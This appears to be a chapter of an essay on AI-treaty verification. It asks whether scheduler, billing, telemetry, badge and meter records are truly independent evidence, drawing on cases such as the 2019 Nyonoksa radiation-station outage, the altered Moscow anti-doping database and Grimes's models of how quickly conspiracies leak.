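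These maps go out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that an audit before a service starts, as in Independence-as-a-Service, cannot detect risks that later updates introduce. It proposes a new audit at every important change. Inspectors also often look at old records. If they receive the March records in June, they need to know who could have altered them at any time in between.

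Laboratories would have good reasons to resist listing every component and administrator behind their records. Such a list is commercially sensitive, and a thief could use it to work out which passwords to steal. A reasonable compromise would be to map only the systems that produce and store the records being compared, and to let inspectors read the map on the laboratory's premises.

### Five records that amount to two

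A hypothetical example shows what the adapted method can find. A laboratory rents a managed cluster, and inspectors obtain five records for March: the scheduler accounts, the cloud provider's invoice, the chip telemetry, the badge logs and the electricity company's meter readings. All five agree. The laboratory, the cloud provider and the electricity company have different owners, and the inspectors received each record directly from its keeper, so someone who holds the first view would find little to object to.

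The inspectors now ask how each keeper produces its record and who can change it. They learn that one contractor's administrators, group G, maintain the servers that hold the first four records. Group U is the electricity company's metering staff.

| Record | What it is based on | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounts | Jobs as they run | G |
| Cloud invoice | The scheduler accounts | G, or the provider's billing staff |
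| Chip telemetry | Readings from the chips | G, or the data centre's technicians |
| Badge logs | Signals from the door readers | G, or the security desk |
| Utility meter | Power entering the site | U |

The top of the fault graph is now the event that all five records are false and agree with one another. An AND gate joins the five records, and for each record an OR gate joins the groups that can change it. Choosing one group for each record gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 combinations. Every combination includes U, and every combination includes G because only G can change the scheduler accounts. One combination contains only these two groups, so {G, U} is the only minimal risk group.

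The five records amount to two independent ones, the meter readings and any one of the other four. A forger would therefore need only two groups of accomplices, rather than the five an inspector would expect from counting records. If the inspectors had not asked for the meter readings, G could have falsified everything alone.

Those two records are not equally informative. Suppose that G's administrators delete 50,000 chip-hours of forbidden jobs and make their other three records match. If a busy chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt more than an idle chip, the meter will show 50,000 kilowatt-hours that the other records do not account for. But the meter cannot detect relabelled jobs, so the inspectors have to rely on records that G can alter to determine what the chips were working on.

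The map also shows which repairs would add independent records. If the billing, telemetry and badge systems each had their own administrators, the number of independent records would rise from two to four. To add a fifth, the provider would have to meter the laboratory's usage separately, because the invoice and the scheduler accounts would otherwise still have a common origin.

### Suppliers that many laboratories share

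Group G works at one site, but some suppliers serve a large part of the AI industry. In December 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, the main developer of the Slurm scheduler. More than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm, according to Nvidia, and so do developers of large AI models. heise online's *Nvidia acquires open-source provider SchedMD* puts SchedMD's staff at 40 and lists the cloud company CoreWeave among its customers.

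Nvidia also sells more AI chips than anyone else and supplies the software that reads their utilisation and temperature. At a laboratory that runs Slurm on Nvidia chips, one company is now the main developer of the programs behind both the scheduler accounts and the chip telemetry. Before the purchase, these two records had separate suppliers. Nothing had to change at the laboratory for this to happen, so a map of its systems that inspectors made a year earlier would be out of date.

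In a second purchase, Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The US Justice Department has asked how the deal would affect competition and has also looked at the purchase of SchedMD. Nvidia has promised to keep Slurm open source and Hugging Face open to other companies' chips. These promises matter to competitors but leave open who could alter a customer's records.

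Whether a software supplier's owner can alter a customer's records depends mainly on where the records are kept. Customers run the Slurm job scheduler on their own machines, so buying SchedMD, its developer, did not give Nvidia direct access to their job records. Nvidia could affect those records through an update, or through a support engineer whom the customer lets into the system. But outsiders can read Slurm's code, and supercomputer centres in many countries would receive the same update, so somebody might notice that it miscounted jobs. The update would also have to recognise the jobs it was meant to hide, and it could not change copies of older records that the customer had already given to the inspectors.

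A supplier that hosts the records has much more power over them. If a laboratory keeps its code on Hugging Face, the platform's administrators could alter or delete the stored copy, but not the copies on the engineers' own machines. Git, which the platform uses, gives each saved change an identifier calculated from its content and history, so comparing the stored copy with an engineer's would expose the edit. This protection is of little use if the engineers are helping the forger.

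Updates can still be dangerous. In 2020 attackers put malicious code into an update of a network management program made by SolarWinds, an American software company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the attackers then broke into only a small number of them, and nobody raised the alarm for months. Someone who controlled a scheduler's updates could likewise leave most customers alone and target one laboratory.

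Inspectors can't treat every shared component as disqualifying, because almost any two computer systems share something. In Zhai's sample graph, libc6, a basic library found on most Linux servers, is one of the risk groups with a single member. If sharing libc6 made two records count as one, hardly any records would be independent. It makes more sense to ask how hard it would be to forge records through each component. G's administrators could change four records in an evening with passwords they already have. Nvidia would need a targeted update that no other customer noticed, and the developers of libc6 would find it harder still. The inspectors should put all three on the map and worry most about G.

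Events at competing companies can also look like separate evidence when a shared contractor links them. In 2026 Meta and Google both had incidents during tests run by the same security-testing contractor, Irregular. An inspector who checked only ownership would treat the two companies' reports as independent. But if a fault in the contractor's test arrangements caused both incidents, the second report would add little to the first as evidence about the AI models. Inspectors who compare test results from several laboratories should therefore find out who ran the tests.

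### Separate programs that fail together

Even records with no component in common can share errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on a popular method for making software reliable, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who were not allowed to work together, wrote 27 versions from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

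Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected if the failures had been independent. Some of the students had made equivalent mistakes at the same difficult points. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers.

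The factor of ten comes from one problem and a group of students, so we can't infer much from it about how often commercial programs fail together. But the experiment does show that separate authorship does not guarantee independence. A dependency graph would have listed 27 programs with no code in common and missed their shared mistakes.

A laboratory could exploit such a mistake without forging anything. Suppose two unrelated companies write the scheduler and the telemetry software, and both programs save storage space by leaving out any activity shorter than a minute. Engineers who knew this could split a forbidden experiment into thousands of 50-second jobs. The two records would agree with each other, but both would omit the experiment. The electricity meter would still register the power used, because it adds up all the energy entering the site, however short each job is. Inspectors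 should therefore choose records that measure different things, in addition to checking that the records come from different systems.

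## The view that a host state can command every record keeper on its territory

In the example of the five records, mapping the shared systems showed that a forger would need help from two groups, the contractor's administrators (G) and the electricity company's metering staff (U). A laboratory acting alone might struggle to recruit both. But if the suspect is the state where both groups live and work, one ministry may be able to order both to help, which would make that ministry a risk group with a single member in the fault graph.

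The arms-control sceptic objects that comparing records is unreliable when a government wants the forbidden research to continue. The government may control the cloud companies, utilities, banks and tax office that keep the records, so their agreement may be no stronger as evidence than a single government statement. The sceptic can accept that ownership checks and dependency graphs would catch many dishonest companies, but denies that they help in this case.

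### How a state can command a record keeper

A state has the most direct control over record keepers it owns. China's central government controls China Telecom, one of the country's largest cloud providers, and State Grid, which delivers electricity to most of China. Russia's government controls Rostelecom, a major data centre operator. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI and cloud company Humain in 2025. In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, chairs the AI and cloud group G42.

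Democracies own record keepers too. The French state has owned all of the electricity company EDF since 2023. It also holds about 23% of Orange, which founded the cloud company Bleu with the consultancy Capgemini to offer Microsoft's services to public bodies and other sensitive customers. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI's Colossus data centre draws power from a city-owned utility, which buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation.

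Private firms also depend on the state. Banks need licences, and regulators often set the prices that utilities may charge. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from raising about $34 billion in a share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before. Other companies could infer that opposing regulators was risky without receiving a written order.

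American companies have also cooperated without a court order. After the attacks of September 2001, large telephone companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without warrants, and in 2008 Congress protected them from the resulting lawsuits. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a role for cloud providers that would give officials another regular channel to those providers.

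### What Chinese and American law allows

Western critics most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for the help they need. The law does not define "assist" or require a court order. It requires the agencies to respect lawful rights and gives people a right to report abuses, though a company would be reporting them to the same state that made the request.

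The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Article 35 requires police and state security agencies to follow a strict approval procedure when they need data for national security or a criminal investigation, and it requires organisations to cooperate. Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an inspector from a treaty body would count as foreign law enforcement. A cautious cloud provider would ask the government before replying, so the inspector would lose the direct channel that the auditor's view relies on. The treaty would need to settle the inspector's status in advance.

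In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communications and computing services to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data are stored abroad. A judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer about the demand. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand certain billing records from communications companies without a judge's approval, and can impose secrecy that the company may challenge in court.

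Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary power that Congress has repeatedly renewed, allows the government to direct providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In April 2024, Congress renewed it for two years and extended it to many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

American companies therefore have more opportunities to go to court than Chinese ones. But both governments can demand data in secret, so inspectors can infer very little from a provider's silence about such demands.

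### Obtaining a record and falsifying it

None of these provisions expressly authorizes a government to make a company falsify its records. An official who copies the electricity company's meter file does not change the original. Critics who infer from the National Intelligence Law that every Chinese invoice is worthless, or from the CLOUD Act that every American one is, overlook the difference between obtaining records and falsifying them.

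Access still helps a forger, who needs to know what each record contains to make several of them match. A secret demand for data can provide this information without alerting the inspectors. Chinese officials could also argue that "assist" in Article 7 is broad enough to cover changing a record.

The US Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books. Section 13(b)(3) lifts this duty for anyone cooperating with a federal agency on a matter of national security, if the head of the agency has issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it, and the agency must report its use of the power to the intelligence committees of Congress. The provision doesn't compel anyone to falsify records, and other laws against fraud still apply. But a listed cloud company could keep inaccurate books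 at the government's request without breaking the Act's bookkeeping rules.

A direct order to falsify records would probably meet more resistance in an American court. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could make a company create such a tool. An order to create false invoices for foreign inspectors would go considerably further than the order to Apple.

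These legal differences matter for what a company would do if its government asked openly, but they offer less protection against a covert operation. Intelligence officers may recruit an administrator or break into the billing system without asking the company, and a government prepared to violate an arms control treaty might also violate its own accounting law.

### The radiation stations that went silent in 2019

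On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman later appeared to confirm that it happened during a test of a nuclear-powered missile.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has 80 stations worldwide that detect radioactive particles and gases in the air, including seven in Russia. The organisation funds the Russian stations, but the Russian Defence Ministry runs them (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*). The ministry therefore controlled the detectors best placed to pick up an accident at a military site.

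The first stations stopped sending data two days after the explosion, and by 13 August only two of the seven were still transmitting. The organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried particles from the site. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists simulated arrival dates of 10 August at Dubna, 11 August at Kirov and 13 August at Zalesovo in Siberia, all three of which stopped transmitting. The two stations that kept working, at Ussuriysk and on Kamchatka, were away from the plume's path, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

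Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the organisation's mandate did not cover weapons development. His legal argument had some merit, because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force and the network runs provisionally. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory. By the time Ryabkov spoke, the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending the missing data.

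Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calculated the odds of a coincidence. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports his conclusion that five independent failures within days of each other were extraordinarily unlikely. A made-up failure rate gives a sense of the scale. If each station had a 10% chance of being down in any given week, and the failures were independent, the probability that at least five of the seven would be down in the same week is

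21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about once in 109 years. Such a calculation counts against five separate faults, but it leaves open a single fault in equipment that all five stations shared. The pattern is better evidence against that explanation, since a broken communication link would be unlikely to single out the stations in the path of the plume.

Stations outside Russia still detected the explosion. *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia*, from the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, describes an infrasound signal, too low for people to hear, recorded at Bardufoss in northern Norway. Seismic instruments registered the same event, so the explosion must have been in contact with the ground or the water. These signals gave its time and approximate place, but could not identify the radioactive material. NORSAR's radiation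 detector on Spitsbergen was upwind and registered nothing unusual. NORSAR said that with the downwind Russian stations offline, the test-ban network had no relevant radiation data. Outside Russia, the stations with the best chance of detecting the particles were in Mongolia and northern China, but the CTBTO did not report what they had measured.

Jeffrey Lewis, another researcher at the James Martin Center, told The Independent that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. He was right about the event, but withholding was probably more effective at hiding the mixture of isotopes, which could have helped foreign experts understand the missile's engine.

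Some of this information came from another part of the Russian state. Roshydromet, the weather service, reported that radiation in parts of the nearby city of Severodvinsk had risen 16-fold. It later listed four isotopes it had found there, which indicated nuclear fission and so suggested a reactor. This does not fit well with the sceptic's view that a state controls what all its agencies report. But Pollack thought the list revealed little beyond the fact of fission, so Roshydromet may have had permission to publish it.

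### The Moscow laboratory's altered database

The Moscow anti-doping laboratory is a closer parallel to an AI laboratory under inspection, because outside investigators wanted its database and the host state had years to prepare that database. In 2016 the law professor Richard McLaren reported to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) on a scheme that ran from at least 2011 to 2015 to protect Russian athletes who used banned drugs.

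*CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), an award by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, describes the scheme. When a first test looked positive, a go-between obtained the athlete's name from RUSADA, the national anti-doping agency. A deputy sports minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete, in which case the laboratory reported the sample as clean. McLaren found that the security service, the FSB, had also taken part. These bodies had different staff and official duties, but one ministry directed the falsification.

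WADA needed the laboratory's database and the raw measurements behind it to prosecute the athletes. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency under the president's direct control, had sealed off the laboratory's data and samples during a criminal investigation, and the authorities refused access for years. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA, which it had suspended in 2015, on condition that WADA receive authentic data by 31 December. Sport Resolutions (2018) reported that a five-person team went to Moscow in December but left without the data after officials objected that its equipment was not certified under Russian law. WADA obtained a copy in January 2019, which it said was about 24 terabytes.

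By then WADA had another copy of the same database, made in 2015, which a whistleblower had supplied in 2017. The two copies matched in many respects, but hundreds of suspected positive results in the older copy were missing from the newer one, according to Infobae's *WADA Compliance Review Committee recommends series of strong consequences for RUSADA non-compliance* (2021).

The forgers also planted messages meant to show that Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director and the main witness against Russia, had been extorting money from athletes, WADA (2021) explained in a legal note. They then set back the dates on computers and files so that the data would seem untouched since 2015, according to the review committee's report, which TASS quoted. Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) reported that the changes continued until 16 January 2019, the day before WADA retrieved the database.

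RUSADA argued that the changes came from routine operations and unstable computer systems. The Investigative Committee of Russia blamed Rodchenkov and unidentified people for distorting the database, and objected that nobody had established the origin and validity of the whistleblower's copy. The objection was reasonable, since an opponent of the Russian government could have forged the copy. But the disks that Russia had kept also showed signs of tampering. Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), citing the forensic findings, noted that every recorded activity on one disk had a creation date of 14 August 2015.

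The arbitrators ruled against RUSADA in December 2020. They had no doubt that the manipulation was deliberate, and noted that it took place while the laboratory was supposedly a crime scene under the Investigative Committee's supervision. They restricted Russian participation in major sports events for two years, instead of the four that WADA wanted. RUSADA protested that it had never controlled the database, but the arbitrators held it responsible because otherwise a government could escape the consequences by interfering through another body. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, so that a host state could not blame a utility or a contractor for a forged record.

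### Gaps that inspectors can see and forgeries they may miss

When the Russian stations stopped transmitting, the CTBTO knew within days which data it lacked. Most of the Moscow database, by contrast, arrived intact, with a false history to explain the rest. If WADA had received only the 2019 copy, it would have had to detect the forgery from whatever traces the forgers had left on the disks.

A treaty can penalize missing data without requiring proof of what the data would have shown. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. The two Russian cases suggest that such a rule should make sending the records compulsory and require the parties to agree on the inspectors' equipment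 before the first visit. The rule should also allow for accidental breakdowns, perhaps by giving the host state a few days to restore the data or admit an inspector. Inspectors should check late records more closely, since somebody may have edited them in the meantime.

Such a rule does nothing about forged records that arrive on time and agree with one another. A host state that knows its silence will count against it has more reason to falsify records, if it can coordinate the record keepers. It is hard to say how often states manage this. Historians and journalists mostly write about forgeries that somebody exposed, so the known cases probably make inspectors look more successful than they are.

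### Where a host state's reach ends

States differ in how far they can compel firms, and a state may find some requests easier to enforce than others. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. The press reported the order within weeks, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain rather than build a way around it. Chinese companies sometimes resist too. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. But they were protecting a commercial asset and might be less willing to refuse a request about a secret military project.

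Resistance may also fail without outsiders noticing. Yahoo challenged an American surveillance order before a secret court and lost in 2008. The public learned only in 2014 that the government had threatened the company with fines of $250,000 a day. An inspector who counts on companies to refuse should ask whether they could refuse publicly, and what would happen to them if they did. The inspector may have to plan for the treaty's most controlling member in any case, because governments are unlikely to sign an agreement that officially treats some members' companies as more trustworthy than others'.

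Foreign record keepers offer better protection. A laboratory may buy chips from a company in another country, pay through a foreign bank or rent computing from a provider with no business in the host state. If the host state changes the laboratory's purchase ledger, it cannot order the foreign seller to change the matching invoice. Storing a copy on a foreign server is not enough, because a government may have power over the company that controls the server, as the CLOUD Act illustrates. Inspectors should therefore ask which governments could give orders to the people who can edit the record.

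Foreign links can also give inspectors leverage over records inside the host state. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The case suggests that even a state with extensive power over its companies may open their files if refusing would do it enough harm, although access does not prove that the records are genuine.

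Foreign records have two weaknesses. They mostly show what a laboratory bought rather than how it used its purchases, and their keeper may answer to a rival government that has reasons to lie. If an American chip company's sales records implicated a Chinese laboratory, China could object to them much as Russia objected to the whistleblower's database. If there is a seller in a third country, its records would be more convincing.

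States can also gather evidence through satellites and spies without the host's cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers these methods useful for learning the broad outline of another state's activities, but argues that they cannot reliably reveal the details of its computing. Inspectors who want to know what the chips were doing will still need records or measurements from inside the host state, which is one reason to consider sensors that the inspectors own.

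### Copies deposited before anyone needs to forge them

In the Moscow case, WADA had the older copy only because a whistleblower supplied it. An AI treaty could instead have each record keeper send inspectors a cryptographic hash of the day's records every night. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing the file will almost certainly change the string. The inspectors could not read the records from the hash, so the laboratory would keep its secrets. If they later asked for the March scheduler accounts, they could recalculate the hashes and compare them with those they had received in March.

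Suppose a laboratory runs a forbidden experiment in March and the host state decides in June to hide it. Without nightly deposits, officials can alter the scheduler accounts, the invoice and the meter readings until they agree, taking as long as the inspection procedure allows. With the deposits, they cannot change any of the three unnoticed. To hide the experiment, they would have had to enlist all the record keepers in March and prepare matching false entries by the end of each day, before they knew which records the inspectors would request.

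The hashes cannot reveal entries that were false when first recorded, so a state that plans ahead can still falsify the accounts as the jobs run. Deposits are therefore most useful against improvised cover-ups and against states that join the treaty honestly and decide to cheat later. They need to begin before the period that inspectors want to check, because a hash made in June cannot show what the accounts contained in March.

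Inspectors can leave less time for a cover-up by arriving at short notice. Russian officials had about four months between the conditional reinstatement of RUSADA and the copying of the data. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host state has accepted in advance, so that domestic officials cannot tip off the suspect. He points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A government may fear that it would harm its relations with another state by accusing it, so an AI treaty would do better to schedule some surprise visits at random.

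### What a failure to report can reveal

Inspectors who find forbidden research still have to work out who was behind it. The laboratory may have deceived its cloud provider, the provider may have helped, or the government may have protected both. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help to separate these cases. Cloud providers and host governments can often be expected to notice a violation on their own machines or territory before international inspectors do. If the treaty obliges them to report it, a report is evidence that the laboratory they name was complicit, and a failure to report may be evidence that they were complicit themselves.

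A provider's silence is stronger evidence of complicity when an honest provider would have been likely to notice the violation. Suppose inspectors discover an experiment so large that an honest provider would have reported it 80% of the time and a complicit one only 5% of the time. Silence is then 4.75 times as likely from a complicit provider (95%) as from an honest one (20%). If the laboratory had labelled the experiment as permitted work, and an honest provider would have noticed and reported it only 10% of the time, silence would be only about 1.06 times as likely from a complicit provider (95%) as from an honest one (90%). The duty to report should therefore cover things a provider can readily observe, such as a customer exceeding its declared number of chip-hours.

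Existing laws offer little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions it surveyed had a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Brazil's courts and Japan's government purchasers have working reporting rules, but these require public bodies to report to other parts of the same state. According to the survey, this leaves nobody outside the government accountable. A treaty that asked cloud providers to report only to their own ministry would have the same defect, since the ministry could suppress a report and the inspectors would blame the provider for the missing report.

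A better arrangement would give the provider and the government separate duties to report directly to the inspectors. If the provider reports a violation and the government stays silent for a month, the inspectors have a reason to investigate the government, though it may simply have been slow. If both stay silent about something that neither could have missed, the inspectors have reason to suspect both. A government that does report a violation may still have been involved in it. If it expects inspectors to discover a secret project, it may report the project first and present the laboratory as a rogue company. Inspectors should therefore check when officials learned of the work and whether they reported it before or after the inspectors began asking questions.

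## The view that partly dependent sources still constrain a forger

A ministry that orders record keepers to falsify their files needs someone to edit the invoices and someone to change the meter readings. Colleagues who normally see those figures must either help or fail to notice. Any of these people could talk to an inspector or make a mistake that reveals the forgery. On the fourth view, full independence is therefore the wrong standard, because two sources that share a contractor or a government can still be worth comparing if falsifying both takes more people than falsifying one.

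The forger's work also grows with the number of records, because each false record has to agree with all the others. With n records, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep consistent. Four records make six pairs, and the seven kinds of record that a laboratory might keep make 21. Threats may keep accomplices quiet, but they do not stop them from making mistakes. The forgers in the Moscow anti-doping case had the resources of a state and still left signs of tampering.

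### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that a forgery needs m accomplices, and that each has a chance q of exposing it in any year, by talking or by accident. Each one then fails to expose it with probability 1 − q. If they act independently, all m fail to expose it with probability (1 − q)^m, so the chance of exposure within a year is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If each accomplice has a 1% chance of giving themselves away in a given year (q = 1%), the chance that at least one does so that year is about 26% with thirty accomplices and about 3% with three. Over five years, the chances are about 78% and 14%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often people who falsify an AI laboratory's records give themselves away.

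These odds would deter a forger more than they would reassure an inspector. A laboratory director might well abandon a plan that had a 26% chance of being exposed each year. But a cheating laboratory with thirty accomplices would still have a 74% chance of getting through a year unexposed. If no one ever reports an honest laboratory, a year without a report is only 1.35 times as likely at an honest laboratory as at the cheating one.

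### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure the leak rate from real cases. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test whether thousands of people could have kept a faked moon landing secret. He took p as one person's yearly chance of leaking and N as the number of people involved, and treated 1 − (1 − p)^N as the average number of leaks per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then

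1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

For thirty people at 1%, this gives 23% in the first year, slightly less than the simpler model.

Grimes estimated p from three conspiracies that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and solved for the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

- PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. With 30,000 people, p is about 4.1 in a million.
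- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. With 6,700 people, p is about 4.2 in a million.
- The FBI knew for six years that some of its forensic methods were unsound before Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in its laboratory, made this public. With 500 people, p is 245 in a million.

Grimes chose the lowest figure because it favoured the conspirators. He used it again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021).

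The results depend heavily on whom Grimes counted. PRISM and the FBI case both lasted six years, so the sixtyfold difference in p comes from the number of people. He counted whole staffs, although he recognised that far fewer people probably knew. Only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the FBI scandal. If only they could have exposed it, the same method gives a p of 0.44%, about 18 times his figure. The table shows the simpler model's results using these rates.

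| Basis for the yearly rate | Rate per person | Exposure in a year, 30 accomplices | Exposure in a year, 3 accomplices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1% | 26% | 3% |
| FBI case, 28 analysts | 0.44% | 12% | 1.3% |
| FBI case, 500 staff | 0.025% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| PRISM, 30,000 staff | 0.0004% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The chance of exposure is therefore very uncertain, but in every row it is roughly ten times as high with thirty accomplices as with three. The model is better suited to comparing two ways of organising record-keeping than to predicting whether a particular forgery will be exposed.

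Grimes also made a mathematical error. For conspiracies whose members gradually die, he used a formula that is valid only when the leak rate stays constant. As a result, some of his curves showed the chance that a plot had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. A reader comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), criticized this error. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the changing rate over time. Under the corrected formula, a one-off plot by about 1,328 people with an average age of 40 has a 5% chance of exposure within ten years. The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size, which are the relevant ones here because a forger has to produce new false invoices and readings every month.

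### Objections to the estimate

All three cases came to light, and nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed hidden. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) calls this a "potentially biased sample". *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross 2022) points out that the hidden conspiracies may have punished talkers more harshly or chosen their members more carefully. Grimes accepted that the missing cases might make his estimate too high, but thought that his large headcounts probably outweighed this. The headcounts do lower the estimate, but the size of the opposite bias is unknown, so even four in a million is not a safe minimum. An intelligence service that forged records for a secret AI project would probably be more like the conspiracies that stayed hidden than like the FBI's laboratory.

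Grimes's argument is also weak for small groups. Ross calculates that, at Grimes's lowest rate, 100 conspirators have only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century and would need about 7,327 years to reach 95%. Forging a few invoices and logs would usually take fewer than 100 people.

Ross also objects to the assumption that accomplices act independently. A superior who can threaten all of them makes it more likely that they all stay silent. Suppose there is an even chance that the superior is frightening enough to stop all leaks, and that otherwise each accomplice has a 2% yearly chance of exposing the forgery. The average yearly chance per accomplice is still 1%. But with thirty accomplices, the chance of exposure over ten years is about 50%, compared with 95% if each had an independent 1% chance. Adding more accomplices would hardly raise that chance, because in half the cases nobody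 will ever talk. Accomplices who answer to the same boss are like records that share an administrator.

Leaks may also fail to expose anything. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions to political assassinations that never became accepted fact, and notes that officials can divide a secret plan so that each participant knows little of it. A meter technician whose manager asks for a "correction" may not know that it hides an experiment. The model's q therefore has to include both the chance that an accomplice talks and the chance that inspectors can use the report. If an accomplice has a 4% chance of talking in a given year, and one report in four is specific enough for inspectors to act on, q is 1%.

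One criticism of Grimes supports the fourth view. Hagen reports the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Peter Buxtun, for example, learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service and went to the press after managers dismissed his concerns. Hagen replies that all three were still insiders. A forger must therefore worry about colleagues who were never asked to help but could notice the forgery, and a count of willing accomplices omits these people.

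### Whistleblowers and signed statements in AI verification

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to introduce, whereas the layers that monitor chips still need substantial research. But they rate the programmes' effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are (m in the model) and how loyal they are (inversely related to q). Interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie. Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", which seems optimistic for whistleblower programmes and interviews, since a government that intimidates a laboratory's staff will weaken both.

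Scher suggests that laboratories could periodically submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, saying that no restricted research is under way or planned. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Scher calls the signed statements cheap but thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

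That judgement is probably right. A laboratory that picks its own signatories can choose five people who know nothing about the forbidden project and will sign in good faith, so it gains five signatures without adding an accomplice. The statements would be more useful if inspectors chose the signatories from people who could change the records and asked each a narrow question, such as whether anyone had altered the March billing table. If three accomplices then had to persuade five more people to lie, the illustrative chance of exposure would rise from 3% to about 8% a year. A competent adversary could still prepare those five in advance.

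### How common control reduces the number of accomplices

A laboratory that wants to remove a forbidden experiment from both the scheduler accounts and the cloud provider's invoice might need help from fifteen people in its scheduling team and fifteen in the provider's billing department, including those who would otherwise notice. If a single administrator has rights over both systems, the laboratory may need only that administrator, a manager to give the order and someone to check the figures. Reducing the number of people involved from thirty to three would lower the yearly chance of exposure from 26% to 3%.

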